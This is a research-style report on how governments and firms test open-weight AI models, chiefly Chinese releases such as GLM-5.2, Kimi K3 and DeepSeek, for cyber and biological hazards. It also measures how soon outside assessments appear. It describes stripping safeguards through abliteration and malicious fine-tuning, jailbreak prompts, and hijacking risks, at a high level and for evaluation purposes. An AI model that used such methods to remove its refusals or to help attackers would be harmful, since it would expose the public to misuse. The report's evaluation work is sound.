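# Outside testing of open-weight and non-Western AI models for catastrophic risk, 2024 to 2026: which releases were tested, and how late

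## Outside testing for catastrophic risk and the developers it may miss

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers have released many such models since 2024, and the best are now within months of the leading commercial systems. Governments, non-profits, security firms and research institutes test them for hazardous capabilities, which are those that could contribute to mass harm: offensive cyber operations, help with biological or chemical weapons, or dangerous action by a model working on its own. An outside assessment is a test that a body other than the developer designs, runs and reports.

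Outside assessments provide most of the public evidence about some models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested it within weeks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports CAISI's measurements alongside what Z.ai had published. Z.ai had published coding results and called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but it had published no benchmark results on cyber capabilities, safeguards, or agent security (whether an attacker can hijack a model while it handles someone's email or files). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

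### What a test consists of

A tester needs a set of tasks, a model equipped with tools, a scoring rule, and something to compare the score with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives an example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short hacking tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security background, and eight require a specialist with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The score was the average success rate. UK AISI then found older closed models with similar scores and measured the capability gap as the number of months between release dates.

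Short tasks cannot show whether a model can complete a long attack, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The score is the number of steps a model completes, averaged over ten runs. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score does not mean the model could break into a well-guarded company.

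Biology tests are more often written questions. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, introduced errors, described the failed result and wrote three questions about each procedure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts who took the test was 36.4%. A model's score of 30% would therefore be close to a strong human result, though a reader without that figure could easily take it for a failure. Written answers are still only indirect evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

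Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10% when testers left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open-weight models and says it probably underestimates their ability slightly.

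### Ability, refusal and alteration

Testers measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

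That last result shows that refusals can make a measurement of ability unreliable. To work around them, CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with the surrounding filters switched off, and UK AISI tried again when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused. The wording of a request also matters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could refuse an openly malicious question but still build a working exploit when the same job looked like routine engineering.

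A tester can also check whether safeguards survive changes to the model. Anyone with the parameters can train a model further or edit it directly. One such edit, abliteration, suppresses the internal pattern that produces refusals. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and found that its refusals weakened but it still performed most normal tasks. Many assessments skip this step. CAISI tested no altered version of GLM-5.2 and described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting.

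### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or take the model down. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model loses these options permanently on release. Copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors. A company that hosts the model may add its own filters, but these don't apply to private copies.

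*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded service. A reassuring test of the hosted version is therefore weak evidence that the downloaded version is safe.

Open weights also let users keep their data in-house and pay only for computing, and they let researchers study a model's internals. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, argues that open weights help defenders too, because more organisations can inspect and repair their own software. But an assessment can change the decision to publish only if it is finished before release. Once the weights are out, it can still warn defenders and inform the next release.

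### How outsiders get access

Outsiders can test these models without the developer's help, either by downloading the weights or by paying for a hosted service like any other customer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers, which required high-end Nvidia chips. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model through a paid hosted service.

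A hosted service may include filters that the tester cannot see, and results can vary between hosts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli firm, had to run its DeepSeek tests through a single provider after trouble with another. Downloading the model gives the tester more control, but the developer must publish the weights first. Moonshot promised at launch to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. They appeared on November 5, and until then outsiders could use the model only through a service.

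With a developer's consent, outside testers can get access to more than the released model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also offers to pay its testers. In return, they sign nondisclosure agreements and submit their publications for the company's approval. Anthropic went further in one case by giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, unredacted internal documents for a review of Anthropic's risk report, according to METR. An outsider who downloads a model can remove its refusals, read its reasoning and publish findings without permission, but cannot test it before release or see the developer's private evidence.

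### Weakly tied developers

Outside testing may miss developers that are weakly tied to the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, institutes and company teams that work on catastrophic risk. "Weakly tied" means having few staff, funding, testing or policy links to that community, and is not a judgement of a company's conduct. The main examples are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

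Chinese developers' models matter because they are capable and widely used. In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which reports those scores, also cites estimates that Chinese models trail by three to six months and that the gap may widen to nine. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. The committee argues for an American alternative, but concedes that the Chinese models attract users with their low cost and near-frontier performance.

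The developers themselves publish little evidence of safety testing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing open-weight models without evaluations comparable to those that accompanied a similar release weeks earlier. A lab may have run tests that it never published, but outsiders have no way to tell.

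Meta, Mistral and xAI are harder to place. The best reason to include them is that all three have released open weights and, like DeepSeek, cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. A reason to exclude them is that all three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to assess severe risks, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But Zhipu AI signed it too, so the signature does not separate the groups very well. xAI is also difficult to place because its newer models compete mainly as closed services, and A Security's test grouped them with Google's and OpenAI's. It seems best to treat the three as borderline cases and count them where they publish weights.

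Ties also change, sometimes within months, so a label assigned in 2024 would fit some companies badly by the end of 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the Concordia AI assessment, which appeared on November 26, 2026. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed on payment in advance, regardless of the outcome. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and in September it co-wrote a report on open-weight safety with Concordia AI, as Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Z.ai also took down a public ledger of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training and reported a score of 81.0% on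 its own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot disclosed more than Z.ai did for GLM-5.2, but the figures are Moonshot's own.

### A release with outside review: gpt-oss

Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it added web browsing and expert data on biological threats. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The altered models still scored below OpenAI o3, a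 closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger threshold.

The outside reviewers of the method were METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from applying the same method to an older model, and they spent an hour questioning the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on faulty laboratory protocols and replaced a flawed biology test.

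The outside review was narrow. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also remained dissatisfied on one urgent point, because OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry but would not disclose them. OpenAI says it chose a review over independent tests because few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment to repeat fine-tuning on that scale. That reason is plausible, but the choice left OpenAI to run the most important experiment itself.

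SecureBio ran its own tests on the maliciously fine-tuned model, using biosecurity benchmarks, design problems and manual probing. It found that the model generally did better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth. This was much closer to an outside assessment than METR's review of methods, but the results appeared as a summary in OpenAI's own model card.

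The DeepSeek comparison mattered to the release because OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to the hazardous biological ability already available in open models. Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2 during the testing, so OpenAI added both to the comparison. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. In at least one of the biology tests, OpenAI ran the three Chinese models without browsing or malicious fine-tuning and used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past refusals. Their scores there may therefore understate what a determined user could get from them.

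## How coverage and delay are measured

Coverage is the share of a stated list of releases that received an outside assessment of a stated depth. Publication lag is the time from a model's first public availability to the publication of an outside assessment. Both figures can change a great deal with the choice of list, depth and dates, even if the testing stays the same. For example, whether outsiders tested gpt-oss depends on whether METR's review of methods, or SecureBio's results in OpenAI's own model card, counts as an outside assessment.

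### Which releases to count

Developers release too many models for outsiders to test all of them closely, so any list of models needs a rule for leaving some out. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in succession and has a separate family of models that handle images (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

One option is to count only flagships, each developer's most capable general model at a given time. This includes developers that never lead the field, so it clearly shows which ones testers neglect. But it gives a model that trails by a year the same weight as the best one available. Version numbers are also a poor guide to which updates matter. GLM-5.2 was numbered like a minor revision of GLM-5.1, but it took first place among open-weight models.

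Another option is to count every model that led the open-weight field on the day of its release. UK AISI used a similar rule when it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber capability when it came out. Counting leaders suits a study of catastrophic risk because a new leader may give attackers an ability they could not have downloaded the day before, while a model in fifth place probably doesn't.

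Which model leads depends on the measure, however. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.2 at 51 on its general index when the model came out. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 44, and Kimi K2.6 scored 43. With scores that close, whether a model ever led could depend on the index or even the rounding rule. A model could also lead in biology without leading overall. Because UK AISI picks likely leaders to test, its coverage will tend to look good when measured against a list of leaders.

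A list can also weight each model by its downloads, which can change measured coverage substantially. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on November 6, 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. A month later it had about 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. On a list of only those three models, leaving K2 Thinking untested would lower coverage by 33 percentage points if each model counted equally, but by about three if they were weighted by downloads.

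Downloads are a rough measure of use. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will use it through a hosting company, and one download by that company may serve thousands of customers. Download counts also take time to build up, so they are useless for deciding what to test on release day. They can change quickly, too. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January of that year.

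The list of leaders seems the best basis for a headline figure on catastrophic risk, because a single capable attacker needs only one copy of a model. The list of flagships is still worth keeping alongside it, because a weakly tied developer that always ranks second would never appear on the list of leaders.

### How deep a test must go

Outside tests range from a few dozen questions to weeks of work on an altered model. A four-step scale separates them:

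1. Refusal prompts: the tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model answers.
2. Public knowledge benchmarks: the model answers published questions on subjects such as biology, chemistry or computer security.
3. Hazard tasks: the model carries out a job with tools, such as building an exploit, or takes a test that experts built to measure a specific hazardous capability.
4. Worst-case tests: the tester sets hazard tasks after removing the model's safeguards or making a strong effort at elicitation, for example through further training.

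A test should count as serious only if it includes hazardous tasks. Refusal prompts measure whether a model will answer, but a model that answers may still be bad at the task. NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. This result is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the answers would have helped an attacker. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 have the same limit, because CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

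Although knowledge benchmarks measure ability, leading models now score too close together for the results to be much help in judging risk. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, with a margin of error of about two points. But on ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

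Written tests built by experts, such as the one on faulty laboratory procedures in OpenAI's model card, count as hazard tasks even though the model only answers questions. If biology tests had to include laboratory work, almost no model would meet the threshold.

If the threshold were lowered to include general benchmarks, most prominent models would count as tested almost at once. Artificial Analysis, for example, had scored GLM-5.2 by June 17, the day after Z.ai released the weights. Coverage and lag would then no longer show whether, or how soon, anyone had tested a model for hazardous capabilities.

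Narrow security tests are harder to classify. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* had described two by the end of June. The security company Semgrep measured how well GLM-5.2 could find a flaw that lets one user open another user's records. The model scored 39% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. It had to detect the flaw but not exploit it, so this test probably doesn't count as a hazard task. Graphistry, another company, gave the model a capture-the-flag test, and it solved 28 of 59 challenges. This test is more likely to qualify, and if it does, the first serious test of GLM-5.2 came within about two weeks of release.

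There is a good argument for requiring worst-case tests instead. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a recent Z.ai model. An attacker with that much money would use the stripped model, which most outsiders don't test. This stricter threshold would exclude CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, which left the trained refusals in place, and UK AISI's, which used no special elicitation.

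So few organisations can run worst-case tests that a coverage figure based only on them would mostly reflect which ones own the equipment. Hazard tasks cost less to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, though building the network costs far more. Refusals also did little to obstruct the cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Requiring worst-case tests matters more in biology, because models refuse more often there and further training on expert data can add ability. Worst-case tests therefore deserve a separate column in any table of coverage.

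An assessment can also test some hazards more deeply than others. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 hazard tasks in cyber but only refusal prompts on sensitive biology. Calling the model "tested" without naming the hazard would be misleading, so coverage needs a separate figure for each hazard. On the threshold proposed here, CAISI's report counts as coverage for cyber but not for biology.

### When the clock starts and stops

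The delay can start on the day a developer first offers the model as a service or the day it publishes the weights. It can end on the day the tester finishes testing or the day the tester publishes the results.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and published it on July 17, 31 days after the weights were released. Z.ai had already given the model to subscribers of its coding plan on June 13. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2*, a page of independent benchmark results, uses June 13 as the release date, which would add three days to both figures. It seems reasonable to treat those three days as early access for one product's customers and count from June 16, as CAISI does.

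The nine days between completion and publication matter more. The full report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still updating the text on the day it came out. The completion date shows how quickly CAISI can test a model, but the publication date is the right one for a study of public evidence because that is when defenders outside the government could first use the results.

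Politics can also lengthen the interval. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about press reports that officials above CAISI had blocked it from publishing some model assessments, and asked for the justification. His letter does not mention GLM-5.2, and the nine-day gap could easily be ordinary editing. Still, a long publication lag doesn't prove that the testing was slow.

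CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on July 17, 31 days after the model's release. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before, and K3 later outscored GLM-5.2 in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI. A 31-day lag is long for a model that a competitor overtook after 30 days, though it would be short for one that stayed ahead for a year. The report was still useful because nobody could download K3 yet, so GLM-5.2 was probably still the strongest model that an attacker could run privately.

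Kimi K3 shows how much the measured delay can depend on the start date. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had reported that date at the launch. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, seven days after the service opened and four days before anyone could download the model.

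| Model | Start of the clock | Days until test finished | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Early access, June 13 | 25 | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | Weights, June 16 | 22 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Service, July 16 | Not stated | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Weights, July 27 | Not stated | −4 |

Both K3 figures are useful. People could misuse the model through Moonshot's service from July 16, seven days before a government assessment was available to warn defenders. The negative lag means the assessment came out before the weights, so Moonshot could still have postponed releasing them after reading the results.

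Testing K3 early made the assessment less thorough. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They also tested K3 on the simulated corporate network, so the assessment still meets the hazard-task threshold. UK AISI planned to test K3 again, on the same basis as GLM-5.2, once the weights were released.

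The institutes updated their K3 page on August 12. Delay should generally be measured to the first version that reaches the chosen depth of testing, even if a correction follows. If a first version contained only refusal prompts and an update added hazard tasks, delay would be measured to the date of the update.

Developers now often split a release this way. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its own services and promised that the weights would follow two weeks later, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models. The best practice is to measure publication lag from first general availability and also report the date the weights were released, so readers can see whether a test came before the model could no longer be withdrawn.

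It can also be unclear who published first. UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models mentions Moonshot's plan to release K3's weights at the end of July, so it probably appeared no earlier than July 16. It was out by July 20, the date of the newsletter issue *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), which quotes its results. UK AISI's lag for GLM-5.2 was therefore probably 30 to 34 days, compared with 31 for CAISI, so UK AISI may have published slightly earlier. The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.2 on hazard tasks, but its report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), is undated. CAISI's lag may therefore not be the time to the first serious outside test.

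### Releases that nobody has tested

An average of the known lags leaves out releases that are still untested. Those releases tend to have the longest delays, so the average is too short. If outsiders tested one model after a week and left nine others untested for a year, the average lag among tested models would be one week.

An untested release does carry some information. If it came out 12 weeks ago, its lag is at least 12 weeks. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and medical researchers deal with the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Applied to model releases, it gives S(t), the estimated share that still has no outside assessment t weeks after release:

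S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all test times up to t

Here n is the number of releases still untested and under observation just before a given test time, and d is the number first assessed at that time. Each factor is the share of those n releases that remain untested afterward. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical statistics tutorial, explains that every case contributes to the calculation for as long as researchers know the event hasn't happened.

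In an invented list of eight releases, outsiders assess four, at weeks 1, 4, 5 and 18. The other four are still untested when last observed, at weeks 10, 12, 20 and 30.

| Week of test | Waiting (n) | Tested (d) | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.417 |

Two untested releases drop out of observation at weeks 10 and 12, leaving only three just before week 18. The test at week 18 therefore removes a third of the releases still waiting. The estimated median lag is the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less, which here is 18 weeks. The median among the four tested releases is only 4.5 weeks.

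A median works better than a mean here because a mean requires the length of every lag, including those that haven't ended, as *Comparison of survival models and assessment of risk factors for survival*, a study of heart patients, points out. With only eight releases, the estimates are still imprecise. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to estimate the uncertainty, gives S(18) a standard error of about 0.20, so the 95% range runs roughly from 0.02 to 0.82. The median also depends on one late test, without which S(t) would stay at 0.625 and there would be no median to report.

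*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* describes survival times as running from a well-defined date to a given event, so the event has to come after the start. Kimi K3's lag of minus four days doesn't meet this condition. Measuring from when the service opens avoids the problem in this case, but a test that a developer allowed before launch would still need separate treatment.

A more serious difficulty is that the method depends on independent censoring. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that cases that drop out of observation must have the same future risk of the event as similar cases that remain. Here, a release that drops out of observation untested at week 10 must be as likely to be tested later as similar untested releases that remain under observation.

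That is often false. Testers choose models that look capable, so a weak model may never be tested. Suppose the four untested releases in the example were all weak and no tester ever intended to test them. The true share tested would be 50% at week 18 and would stay there. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 58%, because the calculation treats the two releases that dropped out early as if they might still have been tested by then. The median of 18 weeks would also be misleading, because it would reflect testers' priorities more than their speed. Testers would have taken a median of 4.5 weeks to test the models they cared about and ignored the rest.

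A model's chance of being tested can also change over time. Once a stronger rival appears, testers have less reason to go back to the old leader. And if testers have become faster since 2024, testing delays for recent releases, which have been observed for the least time, will differ from those for older ones. Restricting the list to models that led the field reduces the first problem, since each was at least a plausible candidate for testing, but it doesn't account for changes in the testers.

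The share of releases tested within a fixed period is a simpler figure that avoids the assumption. It counts only releases that have been out for at least that long. In the example, outsiders tested three of the eight releases within eight weeks, or 37.5%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate at eight weeks is the same because no untested release has dropped out by then. The fixed-period figure leaves out later tests, and models newer than eight weeks are excluded until the next count. It is still the safer headline figure for lists as short as those for open-weight leaders, with the Kaplan-Meier curve as a check on how long the remaining models wait.

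## Evaluations by the US government's testing centre

CAISI published four assessments of Chinese open-weight models on its own between September 2025 and July 2026. Its parent agency, NIST, has since described findings on a fifth model, GLM-5.3, and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. CAISI measured cyber ability in all four of its own assessments, but did not report in any of them whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it might act dangerously without instructions to do so.

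### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The earliest of the four evaluations appeared on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance. CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak the models and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so any filters on DeepSeek's service did not affect the results.

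CAISI announced that the best American model solved "over 20%" more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. That figure understates the cyber gap. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes a range of 20 to 80% from the report's summary, and scores that CAISI published in December suggest that the low end comes from software engineering and the high end from cyber tasks. The best American model solved 22% more than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. On the two cyber benchmarks in the December table, the best American models solved 82% and 84% more.

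Those two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks software through publicly catalogued flaws. CAISI gave these scores, in percent, when it published its second assessment, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, on December 12, 2025:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
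| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. In the cyber tests, K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench but clearly better on CVE-Bench. Its average score across the two was 45.3, about the same as the 45.9 for gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. An attacker who already had gpt-oss would probably have gained little from downloading K2 Thinking, at least for tasks like these.

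The assessment also illustrates how poorly general knowledge scores predict hazard. DeepSeek R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, but R1 solved less than a quarter as many Cybench challenges as GPT-5.

The K2 Thinking assessment was much narrower than the DeepSeek one. CAISI reported results from eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test, in which the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI reported no tests of jailbreaking or hijacking, so the assessment did not show how readily K2 Thinking would help with an openly malicious request.

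Politics influenced how the government presented the DeepSeek results. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. As Cybernews points out, CAISI based this claim on a comparison with only GPT-5-mini, a relatively small model it chose because it performed at a similar level.

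There is less reason to think that politics distorted the measurements themselves. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026, it reported that the model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick only those that made the model look bad.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI described its procedure most fully in the GLM-5.2 report of July 2026. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and loaded them onto its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. Compression saves memory but can make a model slightly worse. CAISI then used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the maximum amount of reasoning before an answer.

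As a check, CAISI then ran GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, and reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published. A much lower score would have suggested that CAISI had set the model up wrongly or that compression had damaged it. Both tests consist of questions with short answers, so they could miss a fault that appears only when the model uses tools over many steps, such as a badly formatted command. Such a fault could lower the cyber scores.

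For longer tasks, the model worked inside a program that let it reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. CAISI gave every model the same budget so that none could do better just by working longer. It measured the budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The weights matter because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so its total input grows very quickly. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million tokens of new material, and rereading brings its total input to 15 million. Its weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000, or 930,000, which is just within the limit of 1 million that CAISI set for its capture-the-flag tasks.

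The centre tested GLM-5.2 on two cyber benchmarks. One was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The standard error for each score was about three percentage points, so GLM-5.2 was clearly behind both.

The other was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, which start with reaching the faulty code or causing a crash and end with running any program the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is a share of these achievements, not the share of flaws for which it built complete attacks. When UK AISI and CAISI later tested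 Kimi K3, it scored 32% without reaching the final achievement on any of the 41 flaws.

Both cyber benchmarks are public, so some developers may have trained their models on the tasks or on published solutions. In software engineering, GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about four points below the 79% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about 18 points below Opus 4.6. If the cyber benchmarks have the same problem as SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2's cyber scores overstate its ability. CAISI's report included no private test of cyber ability that could settle this.

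### Combining the scores

Different models have taken different tests, because CAISI drops benchmarks that become too easy and adds harder ones. A simple average would be too high for a model that had taken mostly easy tests, so CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty at the same time.

CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

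p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability estimate, even if it took only a few tests.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

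p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of solving it depends only on the difference in their ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. A 200-point lead means about 3.2 times the odds, which is the square root of ten.

In its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, CAISI (2026) estimated the model's ability at 800 points, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds on any given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times. What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

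| V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The three models look almost the same on easy tasks. They differ most on tasks that V4 Pro usually fails, including many that matter for serious attacks.

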